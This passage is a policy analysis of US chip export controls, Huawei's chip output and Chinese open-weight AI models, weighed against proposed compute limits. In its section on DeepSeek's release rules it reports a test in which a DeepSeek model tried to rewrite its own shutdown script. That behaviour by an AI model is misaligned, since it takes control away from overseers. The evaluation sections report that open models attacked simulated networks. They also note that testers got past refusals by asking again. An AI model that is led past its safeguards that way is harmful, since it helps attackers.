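The United States moved to close this gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls within the Commerce Department. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers the foreign subsidiaries of such companies.

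"Significant" means more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Data centres that share work as a single system count together. An operator cannot avoid the rule by importing chips for another purpose and later renting them to a Chinese customer, because that change of use also needs a licence.

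A data centre that already supplied this much computing power to Chinese firms has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose access to chips.

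The effect on Chinese firms could be large. Garcia Herrero (2026) writes in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* that Chinese firms dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia and that the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. If the United States refused every licence and enforced the rule perfectly, China would lose about 1 million of the 2.8 million H100e in ChinaTalk's count. It would keep the 1.8 million at home and any models it had already trained abroad.

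The rule is not a complete ban, however. Officials will decide on licences case by case, and commercial recommender systems, which choose what users see on shopping sites and social media, need no licence. The threshold is also too high to enforce the treaty draft's ceiling. A data centre that rented out 750 H100s would need no licence, and its customer could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days, although reaching 10^27 on the same chips would take more than a century. A coalition could lower the threshold to enforce a low ceiling, but it would then have to monitor far more small customers.

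Enforcement also depends partly on whether the data centre's operator wants more American chips, which would give it a strong reason to obey. An operator that already has all the chips it wants has less to lose, and inspectors would need the host country's help to confirm what it was doing.

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, shows how hard that checking can be. It rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese firms, and American authorities suspect it of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Its deals with Nvidia reportedly came to $12 billion (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

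Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia's own checks found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting cited by Epoch AI. The missing 50,000 would have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none did. If all of them did, they could complete a 10^24 FLOP training run there in about six hours, or a 10^27 FLOP run in less than nine months.

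The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024, a year after the company was founded. In May 2025 the department asked Nvidia for sales records, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, while American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company's sites. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. In November 2026, according to ABC News, Singapore confirmed that it had looked into possible false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia.

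The case also exposed a dispute inside the American government. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The United States can cut off China's access to rented chips without Chinese consent, but it may choose not to when it wants something else from Beijing.

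## Chips China makes itself

A chokepoint lasts only until the excluded state can do the restricted production step itself. China's foreign chips will eventually wear out, but that will not help a coalition much if Chinese factories replace them. The largest Chinese supplier of AI chips is Huawei, a telecommunications company that designs the Ascend line. To make Ascends without foreign help, China needs its own lithography machines, advanced fabrication, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packaging and programming software. It has made much more progress on some of these than on others.

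### Lithography and fabrication

China is furthest behind in lithography. It cannot buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, and Epoch AI expects no Chinese equivalent until after 2030. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the same layer several times to draw finer lines, which is slow and expensive but works. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, noted that ASML could still legally sell China one machine capable of 7-nanometre work.

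SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at half TSMC's density through 2030. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) estimates that SMIC's *yield*, the share of chips that work, is below 50% at 7 nanometres, compared with 90% at TSMC.

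Analysts disagree about whether SMIC has enough capacity. Patel and colleagues estimated that it could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 60,000 in 2026, and that Huawei's AI chips would need at most 20,000. But *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes that capacity as a more immediate constraint than chip design. SMIC was running at 93.7% of capacity by mid-2026, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Both accounts could be right if Huawei gets its wafers first and smaller designers have to wait.

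### Memory

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both identify high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as the tightest constraint on Huawei's chip production. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before the American export controls of December 2024 took effect. Patel and colleagues found that Samsung alone shipped 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and the deadline. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

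China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has to fill the gap. By August 2026 it was making small quantities of HBM3E, the type of memory in Nvidia's H200, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. In October it was planning to start regular production, although only 20% to 30% of its output worked (Hess 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*). According to Downing (2026), *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume a month later. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who had made it.

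Huawei has also designed around the HBM shortage. Epoch AI infers that one version of Huawei's 2026 chip, the Ascend 950PR, uses a slower kind of memory that CXMT already makes in large quantities. Huawei intends this version for processing prompts, which depends less on memory speed than generating answers does. It reserves its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at generating answers.

In 2025, Patel and colleagues judged slower memory unsuitable for leading models. They predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than the 805,000 they expected it to make in 2025. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million in 2026, half of them 950PRs. The HBM shortage limited production, but much less than Patel and colleagues had expected.

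### Packaging and software

Packaging is one of China's strengths. JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and export controls do not cover most of the tools for bonding one die to another. Because SMIC cannot make transistors much smaller, Huawei plans to fit more silicon into each package and, from 2030, to stack Ascend processor dies on top of each other.

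Stacking will be hard to do at scale. Epoch AI calculates that a process with a 70% yield on phone-sized dies would yield only 12% on the largest AI dies, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. Both dies in a stack have to work, so about half the phone-sized stacks would be usable, but fewer than 2% of the large ones. Nvidia expects to ship stacked processors in 2028, on a much denser process.

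Huawei's software, CANN, has long been harder to use than Nvidia's CUDA. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but returned to Nvidia after failing to complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. It now uses Ascends to run models for the public. In December 2026 it released the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). A typical reply starts in 277 milliseconds and continues at about 138 tokens (word fragments) per second, according to DeepSeek's figures in 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026).

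Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, call Huawei's software ecosystem mature and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI still considers CANN, Huawei's software for programming its Ascend chips, years behind Nvidia's CUDA. Whether Ascend chips can train large models matters more for a limit on AI. Such training requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips are beginning to power training runs. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. If each of those chips had half the computing power of an H100, the cluster could perform 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day.

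### Forecasts of Huawei's output

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents. About 510,000 of Huawei's chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. The rest, 240,000 chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory and 750,000 950PRs, need no foreign memory and provide about 500,000 H100 equivalents.

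Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make about 1 million H100e in 2028 using only Chinese HBM, or 1% of Nvidia's output. It assumes that CXMT will increase the wafers it devotes to HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028, and that Huawei will get 65% to 75% of the resulting memory. The wafer figures come from SemiAnalysis, so the two organisations' agreement about memory is not independent confirmation. The estimate also leaves out chips like the 950PR. Making 750,000 of those each year would add about 380,000 H100e.

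In December 2025, the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published a similar comparison, McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*. It used a median forecast at the high end of public estimates and an aggressive forecast twice as high. The table converts McGuire's chip counts to H100e at Epoch AI's rates of 0.76 for a 910C and about 0.5 for a 950.

| Forecast | Year | Huawei's output (H100e) | Compared with Nvidia |
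|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, all memory | 2026 | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 120,000 | 0.5% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | 1 million | 1% |
| McGuire, median | 2026 | 630,000 | Under 3% |
| McGuire, median | 2027 | 1 million | 1% |
| McGuire, aggressive | 2026 | 1.3 million | 4% |
| McGuire, aggressive | 2027 | 2 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI, optimistic | 2030 | 12 to 18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

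The 2030 estimate assumes that China's total memory production will be well above analysts' forecasts and that 30% of it will be HBM. Epoch AI describes the estimate as one rough scenario.

Erich Grunewald forecast that in 2026 China would acquire AI chips equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300s, or about 800,000 H100e. He expected 60% of that total to come from legally imported H200s and only 25% from Ascends made in China. The Ascend share is about 200,000 H100e, less than a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei. His H200 forecast now looks doubtful, since Beijing restricted imports and Nvidia later stopped shipping.

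### The Horinger data centre

Some of this output is at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units on the campus's buildings. From these measurements they estimated how much electricity the computers inside could use, and then which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened.

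They concluded that three buildings were running about 105,000 of the 910C and 8,000 of the older 910B, with a fourth nearly ready. These chips provide about 81,000 H100e (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much. China is less short of buildings and power than of chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States.

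At 40% of its theoretical speed, Horinger could reach the treaty draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about nine hours and Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 in about a year. In practice it would probably take longer. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that a 910C performs at 60% of an H100's level, and at that rate reaching Aguirre's ceiling would take about 15 months.

Horinger is weaker evidence that China can make such chips alone. A teardown of Huawei's 910C found a processor from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million processor dies that Huawei had obtained from TSMC in violation of export controls. The 950 will depend much more on the Chinese chipmakers SMIC and CXMT.

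### What the output could breach

Huawei's output is small compared with Nvidia's but large compared with the number of chips needed to reach the proposed limits. A 100-day run to 10^24 FLOP needs 290 H100e, which Huawei makes every three hours at its 2026 rate. A run of the same length to 10^27 FLOP needs 290,000, which Huawei makes every four months. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei would need less than a day to make 290 and about two and a half years to make 290,000.

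Domestic production also keeps wear from exhausting China's stock of chips. If China received no foreign chips and a fifth of its chips failed each year, the stock would settle at five times annual production, the level at which failures equal production. Even 120,000 H100e a year would sustain a stock of 600,000, about twice what a 100-day run to 10^27 FLOP requires. Production of 1 million a year, the forecast for 2028, would sustain 5 million.

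A higher limit would be safer for a while. A 100-day run to 10^28 FLOP would take 2.9 million H100e. That is more than three years of Huawei's output at its 2026 rate, but only two or three months of output in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for 2030. Blablová and Rahman point out that dozens of companies share the domestic supply and that defects are frequent. Beijing could give one project priority, but that would not fix the defects.

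Tighter controls could reduce output below these forecasts. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often adopted American restrictions six months late or not at all, which gave Chinese firms time to order years' worth of equipment. They also complained that the United States had not put CXMT on its list of restricted companies. A coalition trying to enforce an AI limit might close these gaps, but it could not remove machines already in Chinese factories. Even a 99.9% cut in Huawei's output would leave 880 H100e a year, enough for three simultaneous runs at the treaty draft's ceiling.

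### The widening gap

McGuire argues that Huawei is falling further behind and that this shows the controls are working. The best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's in late 2025, and Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans imply that they will be seventeen times as powerful in 2027. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by then, its total computing power would be less than half of Nvidia's.

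Whether the gap in total output is also widening depends on where Huawei's memory comes from. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. If Huawei loses all foreign memory and makes no more chips like the 950PR, the ratio will rise to about 100 in 2028. But with Chinese HBM alone, the ratio would already be nearly 200 in 2026, so on that measure China is catching up. Measured in years, the gap hardly changes. Epoch AI's full analysis puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's through 2030. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) takes account of a faster schedule that Huawei announced in September and forecasts that Huawei will remain about four years behind in both chip performance and total output.

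This is a strong reply to the claim that controls are pointless because China will soon match American computing power. McGuire says the Trump administration approved H200 sales partly because it feared Huawei as a serious competitor. The gap also makes it less likely that other countries could get from China the chips a coalition refused them. Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it cannot meet demand at home, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026).

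But the gap does not make a fixed limit enforceable, because whether China could exceed the limit depends on its absolute output. The treaty draft's ban on chip research could even help Huawei catch up, since Nvidia's technology would stop improving while Huawei, outside the agreement, could keep advancing. A four-year lag would then only delay Huawei, though perhaps for long enough to allow a short pause.

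### Whether controls sped up substitution

Critics say that the controls caused China to build the chip industry that now weakens them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that chip restrictions were at least as likely to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. It relies heavily on DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, so R1 is poor evidence that Chinese chips are replacing foreign ones.

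Investment figures are better evidence. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought almost no chipmaking equipment in 2022 but $7.3 billion worth in 2024, when it was the world's fourth-largest buyer. Controls also created customers for Chinese chip companies. James describes SMIC as having a captive market for AI chips because of American sanctions, and Shan and Patel say that DeepSeek works with Huawei because it cannot buy the computing power it needs elsewhere. DeepSeek's engineers then find and fix problems in Huawei's software. In China, 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026) says that many technology companies became aware of their dependence in May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on its list of restricted buyers.

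Beijing had begun before then, however. Blablová and Rahman cite a state plan from 2017 that named hardware as a weakness in China's effort to lead in AI by 2030, and Huawei released its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before the AI chip controls. Beijing has also refused American chips it could have had. In 2025 it told developers not to buy the H20. McGuire thought this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips, but Beijing went on to restrict the better H200 after Washington approved it. An article in the state-run *Global Times*, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), cites industry observers who say that substitution will continue whether the United States tightens or relaxes its controls. A state newspaper has an interest in making the controls look futile, but Beijing's limits on buying American chips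 support the claim.

Controls probably made China try harder to produce its own chips while reducing how many it could make. Patel and colleagues estimated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, although many of those would have used foreign memory. Without controls, Beijing would probably still have paid for factories, but private companies would have had little reason to use the chips those factories made. Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese AI chip market before the controls, and developers still prefer its hardware when they can get it. The controls forced them onto Huawei's Ascend chips, which gave Huawei the users it needed to improve its software. Selling China more Nvidia chips might slow that improvement, but it would also give China more chips for a forbidden training run. Refusing to sell them keeps China's stock smaller for now, but would leave the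 United States with less bargaining power later if Chinese production grows.

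## Chinese open-weight models beyond the reach of chip controls

Keeping chips from China limits which models Chinese companies can train, but not who can use those models once they are released. China's leading developers publish the weights (trained parameters) of many of their best models for anyone to download. Even a coalition that controlled every chip factory outside China could not recall the copies. Enforcing a ban on the release or use of models above some capability therefore requires someone to stop developers from publishing them. Because the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, the power to do this lies mainly with Beijing.

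### From training to local use

The developer of an open-weight model posts its weights, the parameters set during training, online as files. Most of the models described as open in *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, come without their training code or data. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* explains that users can adapt a model to new purposes with the weights alone.

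This adaptation, called *fine-tuning*, involves training the model a little further on chosen examples, which can add a skill or remove the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. Once the model runs on a user's own machines, the developer can no longer monitor its use, ban the user or withdraw the model.

Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026, shows how much hardware each step takes. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 could hold the weights, and 24 (three standard servers) would leave room for the text the model is processing. At the treaty draft's price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, 24 would cost about $750,000.

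If Moonshot used 2 × 10^25 FLOP for training, five times the estimate for DeepSeek-R1, then at 40% of peak speed training would take 5,800 H100s for 100 days. That is about 240 times as many chips as running the model takes. The FLOP figure is an assumption, and the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

| Step | Hardware for Kimi K3 | Effect of chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Training | About 5,800 H100s for 100 days (assumed) | Strong if the developer lacks chips |
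| Publication and copying | 1.4 terabytes of storage and about three hours on a fast connection | None |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | Little more than running the model | Weak |
| Fine-tuning every parameter | About 560 H100s, at 16 bytes per parameter | Moderate |
| Running one copy | 24 H100s | Weak |
| Serving millions of users | Many thousands of chips | Strong |

Controls still affect large-scale use. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it introduced K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko adds that publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own computers. A shortage of chips therefore gives Chinese companies a reason to publish. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) makes a similar point about start-ups that cannot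 serve their users and train their next model at the same time.

Someone who wants to run a single copy of K3 can avoid chip controls in several ways. The American rule on rented computing does not cover the small number of chips needed. The treaty draft is much stricter. It would require monitoring of anyone with more than 16 H100s, and K3 at 4 bits per parameter does not quite fit on 16. It would fit at 3 bits, with some loss of quality. A server with 2 terabytes of ordinary memory and no AI chips could also run the model, though slowly.

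Chinese open-weight models weaken the earlier case for holding small countries to a limit without their consent. A state with 2,000 H100s could not train a model at 10^27 FLOP, but it could run about 80 copies of K3. If a Chinese developer later published a much more dangerous model of the same size, the state could run that too.

### How far the open models lag

The best recent measurements of how far open models lag behind closed ones concern cyberattacks. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched each new open model with earlier closed models that performed similarly on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

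UK AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. UK AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it measured in 2025. It regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks and because a model may stall from poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

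Open models were also cheap to use. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at such a network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but this hardly hindered the testers, who asked again.

The lag looks larger against the newest closed models. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, and it warned that its estimate could not predict when open models would make the same jump. Three months later it tested K3 together with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two tests:

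- ExploitBench uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets toward a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 flaws, and K3 on none.
- In The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models managed six and seven.

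The evaluators concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if it was first given network access. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and K3's overall rating was based on ExploitBench alone. Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

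These results don't measure the lag in other fields. CAISI had tested an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, on software engineering, science and mathematics as well as hacking. It was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025 but still trailed the leading American ones.

For a limit on AI, the lag is roughly the time between the first closed model at a given capability level and a comparable model that anyone can download. A lag of a few months might give defenders time to repair their software, but it would not sustain a prohibition unless open models stopped improving before they reached the prohibited level.

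### How widely the models have spread

An official at China's industry ministry said in July 2026 that total downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). This figure doesn't show China's share of the world's downloads, and it overstates the number of users because one automated system can download the same model many times.

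In a joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the US economy already use Chinese open-weight models and that much of this use is hard to track. It attributed the models' popularity to low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance, and said America had no competitive open-weight alternative. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American bet on frontier models could be losing ground to these cheaper models.

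Wide use would make a ban on running these models more costly and less popular. It has less effect on the danger from a single malicious user, who needs only one copy. Governments could order websites to delete the model files, but people who already had copies could share them.

### Future releases still need training chips

Critics of the argument can reply that if chip controls keep Chinese developers from training a dangerous model, Beijing's policy on release does not matter, because there would be no such model to release.

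The strength of this reply depends on where the ceiling is set. Under the assumption above, training K3 already took 20 times the treaty draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so controls have come too late to stop releases at that level. Training a model at Aguirre's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would take 50 times as much computation as K3. Few Chinese companies could do that without state help, and a company that had spent so much might prefer to sell access rather than release the weights.

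Better methods would weaken the reply over time. At the treaty draft's rate of improvement, a developer with K3's computing budget could match today's 10^27 FLOP model in about three and a half years. Published weights also spare others most of the training. Continuing K3's training with a tenth of the original computation would take about 580 H100s for 100 days, instead of the 5,800 needed to train it from scratch in that time.

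The reply therefore holds if the limit on AI is high and brief. If the limit is low or lasts a long time, China could train models of the kind it is meant to prevent, and releasing their weights once would make them available to countries that could never have trained their own.

### Training on American models' outputs

Chinese developers may also depend on American companies' models, as well as their chips. In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. This can pass on some of the stronger model's skill for much less than the cost of developing it. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the data.

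The owners of the stronger models can try to prevent this by closing suspicious accounts and revealing less of a model's reasoning. The committee also wants the government to penalize illicit extraction. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested sanctions, according to the Trivium China Podcast.

If the committee is right, American companies could slow future Chinese releases without controlling chips. K3's results give the idea some support. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain why K3 did so much worse than American models at developing exploits. American companies restrict hacking help in their public products, so a model distilled from them would have fewer good examples to learn from. But a shortage of chips or a lack of interest in hacking could also explain the gap.

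If American companies stopped at an AI limit, Chinese developers would have no stronger American models to copy. They could use distillation to catch up to the limit, but going far beyond it would require their own research. Their dependence on the outputs of American models is therefore a good reason to expect slower progress in China after a halt. Progress would not necessarily stop, since Chinese companies have their own researchers and could learn from each other's published models.

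### What Chinese consent would leave undone

Even if Beijing agreed to limits, the models that Chinese companies have already released, including K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, would remain on private computers around the world, and users could keep modifying them. An agreement could only prevent future releases, and the longer it took to reach, the more capable the freely available models would be.

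A Chinese promise to stop releasing model weights would not bind developers elsewhere, and it would achieve little if American companies published equally strong weights. The House committee's recommendations begin with building an American alternative to the Chinese models. A limit on release needs the consent of every government whose developers could exceed it, and apart from China, the most important of these is currently the United States.

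Both points reduce the value of Chinese consent, but neither gives the coalition another way to stop a Chinese company from publishing its models. Washington can regulate American developers by law, and it can deny chips to developers in most other countries. In China, it has partial control over training, through chips, and almost no control over publication.

### Beijing's policy on open release

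Webster thinks the Chinese government could certainly stop its companies from publishing weights, and infers that it did not consider the releases up to K3 an unacceptable risk. Open models have brought China prestige and foreign users, and put pressure on American companies' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead the government to restrict releases, because it already monitors the internet closely. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests seem more likely to do so.

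In a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for ensuring that AI stays secure and controllable. Webster sees a tension between these aims that Beijing has not resolved. Earlier that month, officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* that policy analysts were warning that the rules might soon change.

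On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its catalogue of restricted and prohibited exports, and invited comments until 15 November (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026). In the meantime, companies have to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad or license it for foreign use. Technology that is already public is exempt.

The draft would place fairly light restrictions on open models. Xie and Huang (2026) report in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, an article for the state news agency Xinhua, that companies releasing AI technology as open source would get automatic licences, in most cases as soon as they applied. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and online services. The draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and require a licence for AI tools that find software flaws. Its effect will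 depend largely on whether officials apply these categories to general models that happen to be good at hacking.

Releases have continued. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was available for download when the ministry published its proposal, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas. Catherine Thorbecke argued in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was not shutting off the supply but making clear that it could. Through registration, the government also learns what companies plan to transfer, which it would need to know to enforce a stricter rule.

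### DeepSeek's own conditions

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek announced its own rules for publishing weights. It will approve open release separately from online service, because the filters on its servers do not come with the downloaded files. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of trials with the provider's filters and 40% without them.

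DeepSeek will compare each new model with the best existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Level in any area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| L1: weaker than the best open model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2: at least equal to the best open model | Tests without filters, measures to reduce risk, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
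| L3: at least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and proof of a sufficient margin below DeepSeek's red lines |

Under these rules, K3 would have been at L2 for cyberattacks because it did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the American models. The committee could still have approved its release.

The scheme's weakness is that its lower levels depend on what other companies have already published. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. If one of them released a dangerous model, DeepSeek could publish a slightly weaker one at L1. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical thresholds. In *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, Liu (2026) doubts that companies will always keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests. A government rule could set one threshold for every Chinese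 developer.

### Keeping dangerous models from non-state actors

Beijing has its own reason to make such a rule. The commerce ministry's spokesperson told Xinhua that AI for generating malicious code could endanger national security and humanity if non-state actors obtained it. The spokesperson also said China wanted to work with other countries on the risks of AI spreading and escaping control. American officials have a similar concern, and CAISI tested K3 partly to learn how much it would help an attacker. In September the two governments set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

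A criminal group that downloaded a dangerous model could use it against either country, so both governments would gain if neither allowed such releases, even if they trusted each other very little. China might even acquiesce by stopping its own releases without signing anything. But this shared interest extends only to who obtains the models. A government can keep powerful AI from criminals by reserving it for its own use, and still train stronger systems in secret.

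A ban on release would be easier to verify than a ban on training. Publication is visible to everyone, and American evaluators could download a model and test it without sending inspectors to China. The United States could learn at once that China had broken its promise, but it could not undo the release because other people would already have copies.

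## Whether denial provokes a race or a conflict

China's existing chips, its own factories and its published models all suggest that withholding hardware would not keep it below a low limit. Denial might also make matters worse. One argument is that it persuades Beijing that restraint means permanent inferiority, so China builds faster. Another is that enforcing a limit on an unwilling nuclear power requires threats, which could lead to war. Either argument could be right even if the other is wrong.

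### The security dilemma

The first argument applies an older idea from the study of war. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis observed that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Britain once needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but such a navy could also seize German trade and colonies, so Germany had reason to worry whatever the British intended. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a later article, explains how this can lead states that want only security to compete with each other, a process Jervis called the spiral model.

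Chip controls could start such a spiral. Washington may see them as protection against a dangerous rival, while Beijing sees them as a sign that the United States intends to keep the most powerful AI for itself. If China then spends heavily on chip factories and conceals its data centres, Washington has new grounds for suspicion and tightens the controls.

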